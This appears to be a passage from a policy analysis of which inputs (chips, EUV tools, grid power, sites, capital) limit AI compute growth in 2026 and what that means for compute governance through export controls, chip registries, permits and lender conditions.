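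A railway could stop raising capital and keep running trains for years. If AI chips last five years, replacing those in 50 GW of servers costs about $300 billion a year, even without growth. A loss of confidence among lenders would therefore shrink AI computing power sooner than it shrank the railways. A surplus of chips would also disappear sooner than the surplus of fibre did. Chips may stay in use for more than five years while compute is scarce, since rents for four-year-old H100s rose in 2026.

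The other difference is the number of suppliers. During the war, the War Production Board (WPB) could move an order from an overloaded factory to another that made the same part. Nobody can do that with EUV tools, because only ASML makes them. Machine-tool deliveries grew more than fourfold in two years, while ASML's tentative plan for 30% growth a year would give 1.7-fold growth over the same length of time. The comparison favors the wartime toolmakers, because they began with spare capacity from the Depression, when millions of people were looking for work.

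Dependence on one source has sometimes led people to develop a substitute. Rosenberg describes how Germany perfected a way to make nitrogen compounds from air after a blockade cut off Chilean nitrates in the First World War. Japan's control of natural camphor from Formosa, now Taiwan, encouraged chemists elsewhere to make it artificially. But replacing an EUV machine and its specialised suppliers is much harder than replacing one chemical, so a shortage of EUV machines could last longer than any of the wartime shortages did.

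## Government action as a test of what binds

Governments keep changing the supply of individual inputs while AI companies build, and these changes are the closest thing available to an experiment on which input limits scaling. For example, if a town raises its number of taxi licences from 100 to 150 and 50 more taxis appear within weeks, licences were the binding constraint. If only three appear, the town was short of drivers or passengers.

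Tightening a rule is a weaker test than loosening it, because a big enough cut makes any necessary input bind. If only 80 of 100 taxi licences are in use, cutting the number to 90 changes nothing, but cutting it to 60 takes 20 taxis off the road, even though licences weren't limiting anything before. Most of the recent government actions on data centres tighten rules, and few are old enough to have changed how many sites open.

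| Action | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on supply | Earliest effect on finished sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal permit order, July 2025 | states and towns still decide most cases | could add | early 2027 |
| Federal orders on large-load connections, June 2026 | six grid operators have proposed new rules | could add | late 2028 in PJM |
| Texas pause, August 2026 | environmental permits have resumed; the grid audit is nearly finished | delays building, may move it | about 2028 |
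| State and local moratoria, 2026 | spreading | mostly moves building | 2027–28 |
| New Mexico gas pipeline | six months late | delays one campus | 2028 |
| US licences for H200 exports, January 2026 | NVIDIA has stopped shipping | could add compute in China | within months |

### Faster permits and grid connections

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for AI data centres that add more than 100 MW of demand, and for the power equipment that serves them. He also offered federal land and told the Environmental Protection Agency to streamline its rules.

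If federal permits were the limit, the permitting order should lead to more sites opening from early 2027, since a typical build takes about 18 months. US capacity additions were already rising in 2026, but builders began most of those sites before the order. Even a jump in 2027 would be hard to attribute to the order, because chip supply and lending terms changed over the same period. Most data centres stand on private land and depend mainly on state, county and utility approvals. The order could matter most for on-site gas plants, where a full federal air review can add years.

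Grid connections are a better candidate for the limit. On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power transmission between states, told six regional grid operators to justify their rules for very large customers or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had wanted more. All six have now filed proposals, which differ on who pays and on whether a project must bring its own power (Holland & Knight, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders*, 2026).

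PJM, the largest of the six, wants to study a new data centre and the power plant meant to serve it together, in one 12-month process. It says this should be twice as fast as the current process, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so the first results would arrive in late 2028. A developer who waited for them before starting an 18-month build would open in 2030.

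A faster study helps only if the study was delaying the project, and PJM is also short of power plants. After its last two capacity auctions fell short, PJM planned a special purchase of 6.8 GW of new capacity for 2028/29. That is under a quarter of the 30 GW it expects data centres to add to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. The purchase was due to start on 30 September, but FERC objected at the last minute to how PJM would divide the cost (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*). Had it gone ahead, the bids would have shown how much new generation extra money can bring by 2028.

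In October FERC also rejected PJM's plan to cut off large customers first in a shortage unless they had arranged matching new generation. FERC thought the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM expects to run short of power from 2027 (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

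Texas already has a cut-off rule. A 2025 state law requires large new customers to accept disconnection in an emergency, prove that they control a site and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. Comparing the two grids over the next few years might have shown whether such rules get data centres connected sooner, but the governor of Texas has since stopped approving connections. Texas also has far more new solar power and batteries, which would have complicated the comparison.

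### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to audit every data centre trying to join the grid run by ERCOT, and to approve none until the audits were finished. Large customers were asking for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its first group study under a new process for requests of 75 MW or more.

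Most developers had faced a 24 July deadline to put up $50,000 per megawatt to join that study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a gigawatt, or about 0.1% of the cost of building and equipping the site. Under draft rules, a developer who withdrew would lose its share of the utility's costs and 80% of whatever remained. Staying in the queue is therefore cheap, so a queue that doesn't shrink during the pause is weak evidence of how many projects are real.

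The pause can't have reduced the capacity opening in 2026, and probably won't reduce 2027's by much, because those sites already had their approvals. Its effect would show in about 2028. Before then, observers can check whether developers are switching to routes that the pause left open. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identified two likely ones, sites that generate all their own power and sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region.

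Building did continue. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, finds that the projects going ahead have their own power and a customer, such as a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection. But developers had turned to on-site power well before August, which suggests that grid connections were already scarce, and the pause adds little to that evidence.

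Abbott then blocked on-site generation as well, telling the state's environmental agency on 21 September to stop issuing permits for data centres, including the air permits that gas generators need. The agency resumed normal reviews eight weeks later, on 16 November. Air permits take so long that such a short freeze would be hard to detect in any later count of finished sites. The freeze was also incomplete. Two campaign groups found that the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects within days of the order, though Abbott's spokesman said it had approved no permits.

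La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports only that environmental reviews have restarted, and grid approvals are a separate matter. ERCOT plans to finish its audit by 10 December and discuss it with regulators on the 17th, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in the November election, has promised her own moratorium when she takes office on 19 January. Developers may therefore have only a few weeks between the two pauses.

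The audit could still add supply. Data centres' requests to ERCOT nearly tripled between October 2025 and June 2026, to roughly 390 GW, a rise far too fast to reflect real plans. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that much of the load wouldn't come. If ERCOT uses the survey answers to remove projects with no land or financing, it can study the rest sooner. About 95% of projects have answered, but by 3 December only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers.

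### Moratoria and where the projects go

Local bans on data centres have spread too quickly for anyone to measure their effects. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*), and New York had started the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports that California cities and counties have passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June. By the day after the midterm elections, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

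Many of these measures block no projects when they are imposed. Oregon City had no data-centre applications when it imposed a 120-day moratorium in November. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) finds that governments increasingly act before anyone has proposed a project. Other measures are short, such as the 90-day one that Denton, Texas, approved. A count of bans is therefore a poor measure of lost capacity.

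When a ban does stop a project, the developer usually looks for another site. Suppose a company has spent nine months securing land and power for a 500 MW site when the county bans data centres, and it starts again in the next county. The country has the same capacity by 2030 as it would have had without the ban, but 500 MW of it arrives nine months late. At $10–12 billion in revenue per gigawatt per year, the delay costs about $4 billion. Local figures would show 500 MW lost in one county and 500 MW gained in another, so only national totals show whether the capacity was lost or just moved.

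In October, after the Texas pause and New York's moratorium, Goldman Sachs lowered its forecast of US capacity at the end of 2027 by only about 5%. That is only a forecast, and most of the sites it includes were already under way. A review commissioned by the city of Colorado Springs found almost no national data on what different kinds of regulation achieve.

The effect probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number of bans. When a few counties refuse, developers build in nearby ones. If Texas, the fastest-growing market, stops approvals for much of 2027, developers will have to compete for fewer places with spare power and willing neighbours. Permission to build could then limit compute even if turbines and transformers were plentiful.

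### A pipeline in New Mexico

Oracle's Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in southern New Mexico that is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, shows how refusals can hold up a site. The campus needs 2.45 GW. Oracle replaced its planned gas plant with fuel cells, which use very little water and emit less but still run on gas, and that gas has to come through a new 17-mile pipeline. After repeated refusals in New Mexico, the pipeline's completion date slipped from August 2026 to February 2027, according to TradingPedia's *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center* (2026).

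In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause covering events outside a party's control. Oracle wants to defer payments if the campus misses its planned 2028 opening but isn't trying to leave the project, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*, which cites Bloomberg.

Gas looks binding here, because more chips or money would not get the campus running without it. But a pipeline finished in February 2027 would still be ready at least ten months before a 2028 opening, so Oracle either doubts the pipeline's new date or is worried about something else as well. The air permit is also unsettled. New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the permit proceedings in August and let them continue in September, but the hearing officer had stepped down by then. SemiAnalysis already expected the campus to slip to 2029. Lenders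 were also demanding higher yields from Oracle at the time, so a right to postpone payments was useful regardless of the gas supply.

The case is good evidence about one site but much weaker evidence about the national supply of gas or power, and Oracle could still expand in other states while it waits.

### Export controls and the H200

Export controls are a shock to one country's chip supply. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and NVIDIA then sold slower versions there until Washington restricted those too. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Sales to China couldn't exceed half of what NVIDIA shipped to US customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25% tariff, according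 to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

This was a relaxation, the more informative kind of test, and its effects should have appeared within months because NVIDIA already made the chip. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a Reuters report that three of them, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, could buy more than 400,000 chips. If US licences were the only limit on Chinese purchases, several hundred thousand chips should have arrived by summer.

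Very few H200 chips reached mainland China. In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August. By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these products to China, but gave no reason.

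The sales figures don't quite fit the count of 600,000 chips. NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, for the H200 and related chips together. At the $25,000 that Epoch AI assumed for an H100, this would buy 96,000 chips. Either NVIDIA hasn't recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales or the count is too high.

Relaxing the American limit therefore showed that a Chinese one was also binding, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors. This didn't show that the companies had enough compute. The H200 does as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had more than seven times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site, where Huawei makes up for weaker chips with more electricity.

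Power was also a constraint. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which can't supply the electricity to run them. Beijing's import rule kept those chips off the mainland, where chips were the scarce input. Allowing for the rest of the site as Epoch AI does, 600,000 H200s at 700 watts each would need about 1 GW, nearly as much as the whole Abilene campus.

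Meanwhile, the rental price of H200s elsewhere more than doubled. At September's price of $4.56 an hour, 600,000 H200s rented out all year would bring in about $24 billion. The true figure would be lower, because adding that many chips at once, equal to a sixth of all the H100s and H200s NVIDIA sold through 2024, would push rental prices down.

On 16 November the US government tightened its chip export rules again, restricting chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies thinks this might cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue next year by $44–62 billion, while NVIDIA's CFO, Colette Kress, expects no effect because other customers are waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If chips are the binding constraint worldwide, Kress should be right, and the rule will move compute between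 countries without reducing the total. If buildings or money are the constraint, some of those chips will go unsold. NVIDIA's 2027 results will be a fair test as long as nothing else cuts demand that year.

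## Why informed people disagree, and what would settle it

People who name different limits on AI scaling often agree on most of the facts. Some are answering different questions, and their dispute disappears once they specify the same date, quantity and country. Others disagree about a number that nobody knows yet, such as how much on-site power American data centres can add in a year. In both cases it helps to find the claim that would change someone's conclusion if it turned out to be false.

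### Disputes that depend on the question

Companies have already ordered most of what they will install in 2027, so next year's limit is whatever arrives at a site late. Bajarin (2026) argues in *Counting Real AI Capacity* that an order turns into revenue only when everything else needed, including the crew that starts up the racks, reaches the same site in the same period. By 2030 suppliers will have had time to expand, and the limit will be whichever of them falls furthest behind demand.

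In *The Goal*, a note from the energy-data company Enverus, Nieboer says he thinks chips are the limit today, as Chiam and colleagues did in March. He reasons that if power were the limit, GPUs would be sitting in warehouses and old ones would be losing value, and he has seen neither. He expects power to become the limit later, as chip factories expand. Patel expects the opposite order, with EUV chipmaking tools as the limit by 2028 or 2029. Specifying the year settles much of the disagreement about 2026, but forecasts for 2030 would still conflict.

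The share of AI chips in use could show who is right before then. Epoch AI estimates that 60 to 80% of all AI compute sold through 2025 was running at the end of that year. If less than half of the compute sold through 2027 is running at the end of that year, then at the recent growth rate chips are going into use about nine months after they are sold, which suggests that buildings and power are the limit. If more than 70% is running, the delay is under five months and chips are the likelier limit.

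Analysts disagree about how much data-centre capacity the United States will add in 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected 21 GW. Sightline Climate estimated 12 GW, with only a third of it under construction, according to Antena 3's *SUA riscă să piardă cursa pentru dominația AI cu China*, a Romanian report that relays Bloomberg. A full-year count should be possible by about March 2027. A total above 17 GW would favour SemiAnalysis, though the two estimates may not be directly comparable because Sightline seems to track mainly large announced projects.

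A second source of disagreement is that some estimates concern a single training run and others concern the world's total compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates how large one run could be and finds that power is the first limit, while Patel asks how many gigawatts of chips the world can make in a year. Both can be right, because a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need more power than any site has today, but its chips would need only about a twentieth of the world's EUV lithography machines in 2030. The limit on a single run matters most if the best models come from whoever puts the most compute into one run, and the world total matters more if progress comes from many smaller experiments and from running models for customers.

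Training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record for a single training run grows fivefold a year, it would pass 10²⁸ FLOP around the middle of 2027. If Epoch AI finds a run of that size by the end of 2027, the limits on single runs still matter. If it finds none above 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, developers are putting their extra compute elsewhere.

The third confusion is between American and global limits. Cope's CSIS paper is about the American power supply because she is concerned with competition between countries. But a gigawatt in Malaysia adds as much to the world's total compute as one in Texas. Patel says over 70% of AI data centres are in the United States, but building is speeding up in Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. Cope also suggests building in energy-rich allied countries.

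Other countries have delays too. The Week reports that Google had to halt work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review. In April, Epoch AI thought a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre building and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the buildout.

Suppose the US share of new AI capacity falls below 60% in 2028. If world sales of compute still grow about 2.5-fold that year, building has moved abroad and the American shortage hardly affects the total. If sales grow less than 1.5-fold while chip prices fall, the American shortage has probably slowed growth worldwide.

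### Tens of gigawatts of on-site power

Most participants agree that the US grid can't keep up. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that it will gain barely 15 GW of firm capacity a year, rising to over 20 GW by 2030. Firm capacity is what a plant can be relied on to supply when the grid is closest to running short, so solar farms, which stop generating at sunset, add little. Factories and homes will also need some of the new capacity. They still expect yearly data-centre additions to rise to 84 GW by 2030, with on-site equipment supplying over 50 GW a year by 2029.

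Patel thinks manufacturers can do this because so many kinds of machine will work. His firm tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment, including makers of ship engines and converted aircraft engines, with hundreds of gigawatts of orders. He expects buyers to accept inefficient machines because doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 only from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

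Nieboer estimates that makers of fuel cells, gas engines and small turbines can produce about 25 GW a year. That is over three times the 7.5 GW a year he counts for data-centre additions, but less than a third of 84 GW. A large turbine ordered from GE Vernova now would arrive in 2031. He also points out that generating equipment provides usable power only with permits, fuel and the right site. Only 5% of the land parcels that enter the approval process get power.

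Workers could also run short. Abilene had about 5,000 people on site for 1.2 GW, according to Patel's interviewer, and at that rate 100 GW would need more than 400,000. Patel calls labour a huge constraint, but expects higher pay and factory-built sections to ease it.

SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to supply only about 3 GW of US servers at the end of 2026. If that reaches 20 GW by the end of 2028, Patel's view will look sound. If it is still below 10 GW then, too few orders are turning into working power plants.

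### More chips from the same tools

Enverus argues that developers with enough money can get power, land and cooling, but that chipmakers can't increase their output of advanced wafers without more EUV tools. It points to Meta, which is paying for more than 7 GW of generation for a single campus. (Nieboer works for the same company and expects power to be the later limit.)

Patel's estimate leaves out improvements in tool speed, which chipmakers are already buying. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML sold 17 EUV tools in the third quarter, close to the pace he assumed. But its service and upgrade business brought in about €400 million more than the company forecast, largely because customers wanted faster tools.

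Memory makers plan to stack DRAM cells in layers, which would give more memory per EUV pass. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of chips takes 2 million passes, roughly 0.8 million of them for memory. If the new design halved the passes for memory, the same tools could make a quarter more AI chips. But Patel doesn't expect it until the end of the decade or later, and the factories would need extensive re-equipping.

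Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reports that customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV tools. That would remove some of SK Hynix's risk, but ASML still has to build the tools. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

Patel assumes that each tool processes 75 wafers an hour. If chipmakers report an average above 110 by the end of 2028, his ceiling rises by nearly half. His estimate should also include older factories if a big American chip designer sells a gigawatt of newly made 7-nanometre AI chips in a single year by then. If neither happens, his ceiling holds up well. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) describes five signals that Enverus recommends checking every quarter, including EUV orders and how fully packaging lines are used.

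### Revenue and spending

Epoch AI found in 2025 that AI labs' revenue was tripling each year. If that continued, revenue would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, which could justify clusters costing $200 billion. By Patel's rough estimate, Anthropic's $20 billion of annualized revenue in March depended on computing equipment and buildings that had cost about $50 billion, or $2.50 for each dollar of yearly revenue. At that ratio, the $730 billion that analysts expected the five big cloud companies to spend in 2026 would have to bring in about $290 billion of new revenue a year, if all of the spending went to serving AI customers.

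Sceptics doubt that customers will pay that much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some of the people surveyed thought the data-centre boom was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without more staff. Many lenders have also become more cautious, at least towards weaker borrowers.

Anthropic's revenue offers an early test. It passed an annualized $47 billion in May 2026, so tripling would take it to about $140 billion by May 2027. If it were below $80 billion by then, it would have grown more slowly than the cloud companies' capex, which has risen 70% a year. That could mean weak demand or a lack of compute, which Patel says is holding back Anthropic's sales. GPU rents would help to separate the two explanations, because if they fell as well, the cause would be weak demand.

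### One site or several

Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and Epoch AI's own design spreads a 10 GW run over many sites. But developers still seem to prefer single campuses. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say many leading developers are planning campuses of over 5 GW in Texas with their own power.

The largest US data center planned for the end of 2030 was 3,328 MW (about 3.3 GW) when Good Judgment Open's forecasting question *How powerful will the largest announced frontier data center* (2025) opened in late 2025. Epoch AI and EPRI expect the largest training run to draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, so if the trend holds, developers will need bigger campuses or several at once.

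If power for the largest run keeps doubling each year, it will reach about 2 GW in 2029. Local power will no longer limit training if a second campus supplies at least a quarter of that year's largest run. If the whole run is on one campus, developers still think a single site is worth the trouble, and the power available at the best site still limits training.

### What forecasters expected

None of the published forecasts below predicts which input will run short first, but several estimate amounts of individual inputs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports answers from 339 experts. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives scenarios based on state-level data, and Manifold's *100GW AI training run before 2031* is a question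 on which people bet play money.

| Source | Quantity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, late 2025 | world capacity of data centres of 100 MW or more, end of 2030 | experts 92 GW, superforecasters 86 GW, public 83 GW |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025 | AI's share of US electricity in 2030 | 7% |
| EPRI, 2026 | all data centres' share of US electricity by 2030 | 9–17%, up from 4–5% |
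| Manifold, April 2025 | chance of a 100 GW training run before 2031 | 37% |

Manifold's 37% came from about a dozen traders and deserves little weight, since 100 GW is six times the top of the range given by Epoch AI and EPRI.

The panel's forecast is a more serious challenge to the analysts who predict shortages. In that forecast, capacity grows from 36 GW in 2024 to 92 GW in 2030, which is about 17% a year, or roughly 9 GW of new capacity annually. That would hardly strain EUV tools, since even a quarter of the 2030 fleet could make 50 GW of AI chips a year. SemiAnalysis forecasts that annual additions will rise steadily from 21 to 84 GW, which implies about 235 GW of new capacity in the United States alone between 2026 and 2030. SemiAnalysis also counts smaller sites, but that can't explain most of the gap.

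The panel answered in November and December 2025, before the 2026 surge in orders. Its experts also underestimated AI progress. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026, but a new model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That error is only weak evidence about their judgement of construction, because it concerned software. If large data centres pass 92 GW before the end of 2028, two years ahead of the panel's forecast, the panel was much too cautious and the argument over ceilings becomes urgent.

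### Where Patel and CSIS part

In her CSIS paper, Cope reasons that AI progress depends on how much electricity is available and how efficiently computers use it. New data centres wait for grid connections, transformers and permits, so she concludes that electricity, "not silicon", sets the limit on new compute. She cites a 2024 warning from ASML that energy use could cap training if the industry doesn't deal with cost and power. (ASML sells the tools for making more efficient chips, so the warning suits its business.)

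Patel accepts nearly all of this, including that power and buildings were recent bottlenecks, that grid connections are slow and that electricians are scarce. His firm expects the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027. Cope thinks that markets could fix these problems eventually, but that competition with other countries may not leave enough time.

Cope and Patel agree that the grid is slow to expand, but disagree about whether this will cause a shortage of electricity. Cope doesn't estimate how much on-site power companies could add or how many chips factories could make, so she never compares the two. Patel estimates both and concludes that power can grow faster than chip production.

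His conclusion depends on how much of the EUV fleet makes AI chips. The table assumes that the United States installs 70% of the chips, that sites need 25% more power than their servers draw, and that data centres get all 20 GW of new firm grid capacity in 2030.

| Share of 2030 EUV fleet making AI chips | Chips made worldwide | Power for the US share | On-site power needed that year |
|---|---|---|---|
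| 25% | 50 GW | 44 GW | 24 GW |
| 50% | 100 GW | 88 GW | 68 GW |
| 100% | 200 GW | 175 GW | 155 GW |

Nieboer counts 25 GW a year of equipment, which is just enough in the first row, so chips would be the limit and Patel would be right. If half the EUV fleet made AI chips, US data centres would need nearly three times as much equipment, and power would be the limit unless manufacturers expanded or large turbines filled the gap. If every EUV tool made AI chips, as in Patel's headline figure of 200 GW, Cope would almost certainly be right about the United States.

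Patel also estimates that batteries or extra plants to cover the grid's few peak hours could free up about 200 GW for data centres. On the middle row's figures, that would replace on-site power for about three years. He concedes that the regulation "is not easy", and Cope could fairly answer that regulation is a large part of the shortage she describes.

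## What the answer changes for AI governance

Whether Cope or Patel is right determines which officials can influence AI development. Suppose a country has enough chips for 100 units of compute and enough power for 60. If foreign export controls cut its chip supply by 30%, it has chips for 70 units and can still run 60. The controls would have to remove more than 40% of the chips before they reduced compute. A 30% cut in power would immediately reduce compute to 42 units.

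The value of a reward also depends on which input is scarce. SemiAnalysis estimated that a gigawatt of rented chips earns $10–12 billion a year, so connecting a one-gigawatt site to the grid six months sooner is worth $5–6 billion to its owner. The owner would probably accept safety audits and regular reports in exchange. Offering more chips to a country short of power would get nothing in return, because it can't run all the chips it already has.

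A complete ban on chips would work in either case, but smuggling, exemptions and delays make real controls incomplete.

### What makes an input controllable

Compute governance means influencing AI development through the hardware it runs on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for it, based on four properties of AI chips. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings with heavy cooling and power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy published data or algorithms. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their production is also concentrated in very few firms.

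These properties could help a government see who is developing powerful AI, direct compute towards uses it favours, and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. They didn't rate electricity, data-centre sites, memory or capital, so the table applies the same tests to those inputs, based on supply conditions in 2026.

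| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Made or supplied by few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | high in large clusters, low one by one | high | high | high (TSMC, ASML) |
| High-bandwidth memory | low once it is inside a chip | high | high | high (three firms) |
| Electricity | high for large plants and lines | medium, since on-site plants bypass the grid | high in megawatts | low |
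| Data-centre sites | high, from satellite images | medium, since another county may say yes | medium | low |
| Capital | medium, since private loans are harder to see | low for the richest companies, high for small builders | high | low |

Chips and memory are the easiest inputs to withhold. Electricity use and sites are easy to see, but a developer refused in one place often moves the project elsewhere.

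### If chips bind

If chips are the first limit, export controls and chip registries act on it directly. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry of AI chips, and NVIDIA has taken a small step in that direction. On 30 November it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool for audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool checks which chips the providers have and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 3% of the 3.4 million newest NVIDIA GPUs in Epoch AI's count.

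Individual chips are much harder to track than clusters. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was about as powerful as an H100, together they would have over five times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site. The smuggling matters so much because China lacks good chips. In a country short of power, the same chips might have gone unused.

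Location checks also miss customers who rent chips. Some Chinese companies rent NVIDIA chips in data centres abroad, so a check would find the chips where they should be. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. Another bill would require chipmakers to track their processors, and a third would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking tools for China.

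Controls could also be built into the chips. Sastry and colleagues describe a limit on how fast chips can exchange data outside an approved group, which would prevent anyone from joining thousands into a training cluster. This limit would hinder pretraining more than reinforcement learning. They also describe a digital licence that a regulator must renew to keep the chip from slowing or stopping, but warn that attackers could use the same mechanism to shut down computing systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such methods feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

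### If power binds

If power is the first limit, permits and grid connections become the strongest controls on AI scaling. Owners will fill every megawatt they get with chips, so satellite images of a site's cooling equipment and substations are a good guide to its compute. If chips are scarce instead, a large site may be half empty, and the same images would overstate its compute.

A data center's power use is only a rough guide to its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips need more than twice as much power as NVIDIA's for the same work. An analyst who doesn't know which chips a data center uses could badly misjudge its capacity.

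Images also don't show what the chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues point out that distinguishing AI training from other work would require reports from the owner, which raises privacy concerns. An electricity meter might help, because training makes a site's demand jump. But batteries can smooth out the jumps, as they did at xAI's Colossus 1, so a developer could use them to hide training.

A power permit limits megawatts but not compute, so an owner can double compute within the same limit in about two years by replacing old chips with new ones.

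In the United States, FERC, grid operators, state agencies and counties share authority over electricity, and none of them is responsible for judging whether an AI model is safe. They could easily collect useful information, because they already ask developers how much power they want and when. Using grid connections to enforce AI rules would probably require new legislation, and developers who generate their own power would avoid enforcement unless the law also covered their air permits or gas supply.

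### If capital binds

If capital is the first limit, lenders and disclosure rules would have the most influence. Anthropic's lenders release its chip loan in stages, and they could in principle require a safety audit as well as a delivery before each stage.

They have little reason to do so unless a law or an insurer demands it. Lenders want borrowers to earn enough to repay them, and a long training pause could threaten that, so they might press a developer to resume sooner than its safety staff would like.

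Lenders also have the least influence over the richest companies, whose borrowing costs barely moved in the autumn selloff. Anthropic moved closer to that group on 19 November, when its stock market listing raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 1.8 GW of servers without borrowing.

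Disclosure rules give governments more information about AI companies that are publicly listed. Anthropic's filing to list its shares revealed its chip-leasing commitments, from which a regulator can estimate how much compute to expect over five years. Regulators could also ask listed companies to report safety incidents and the size of training runs. These reports wouldn't by themselves slow any company down, and private companies could disclose less.

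### How a control loses its force

Developers can partly replace a restricted input. The company with 1 GW in the earlier example would lose less than 4% of its compute if a rule took away 10% of its new chips, because it would use the freed power to run idle old chips. A control on one input therefore cuts compute by a smaller percentage than it cuts that input, especially when two inputs are close to limiting compute.

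The scarce input can also change before a rule takes effect. The main reported shortage changed twice between 2023 and early 2026, while PJM's faster connection studies won't produce results until late 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review written for governments, says the difficulties in producing more AI chips "can likely be overcome". If so, a chip control designed for today's shortage could take effect when chips are plentiful. A registry would still be useful then, because it would show who has the chips even if withholding a few no longer mattered.

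Efficiency gains are a harder problem for rules based on compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the compute and money needed for any given capability. Suppose a law covers training runs above 10²⁸ FLOP, and the compute needed for the same result falls threefold a year. Three years later, a developer could match a 10²⁸ FLOP model with about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 4 took in 2025, and the law wouldn't apply.

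They reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute as long as scaling keeps working, so a few large developers will reach each new capability first and regulators can watch them. This works if the danger comes from the most capable models, but not if it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which becomes available to more people every year. Some specialised models also need little compute from the start. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

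### The training pauses of 2026

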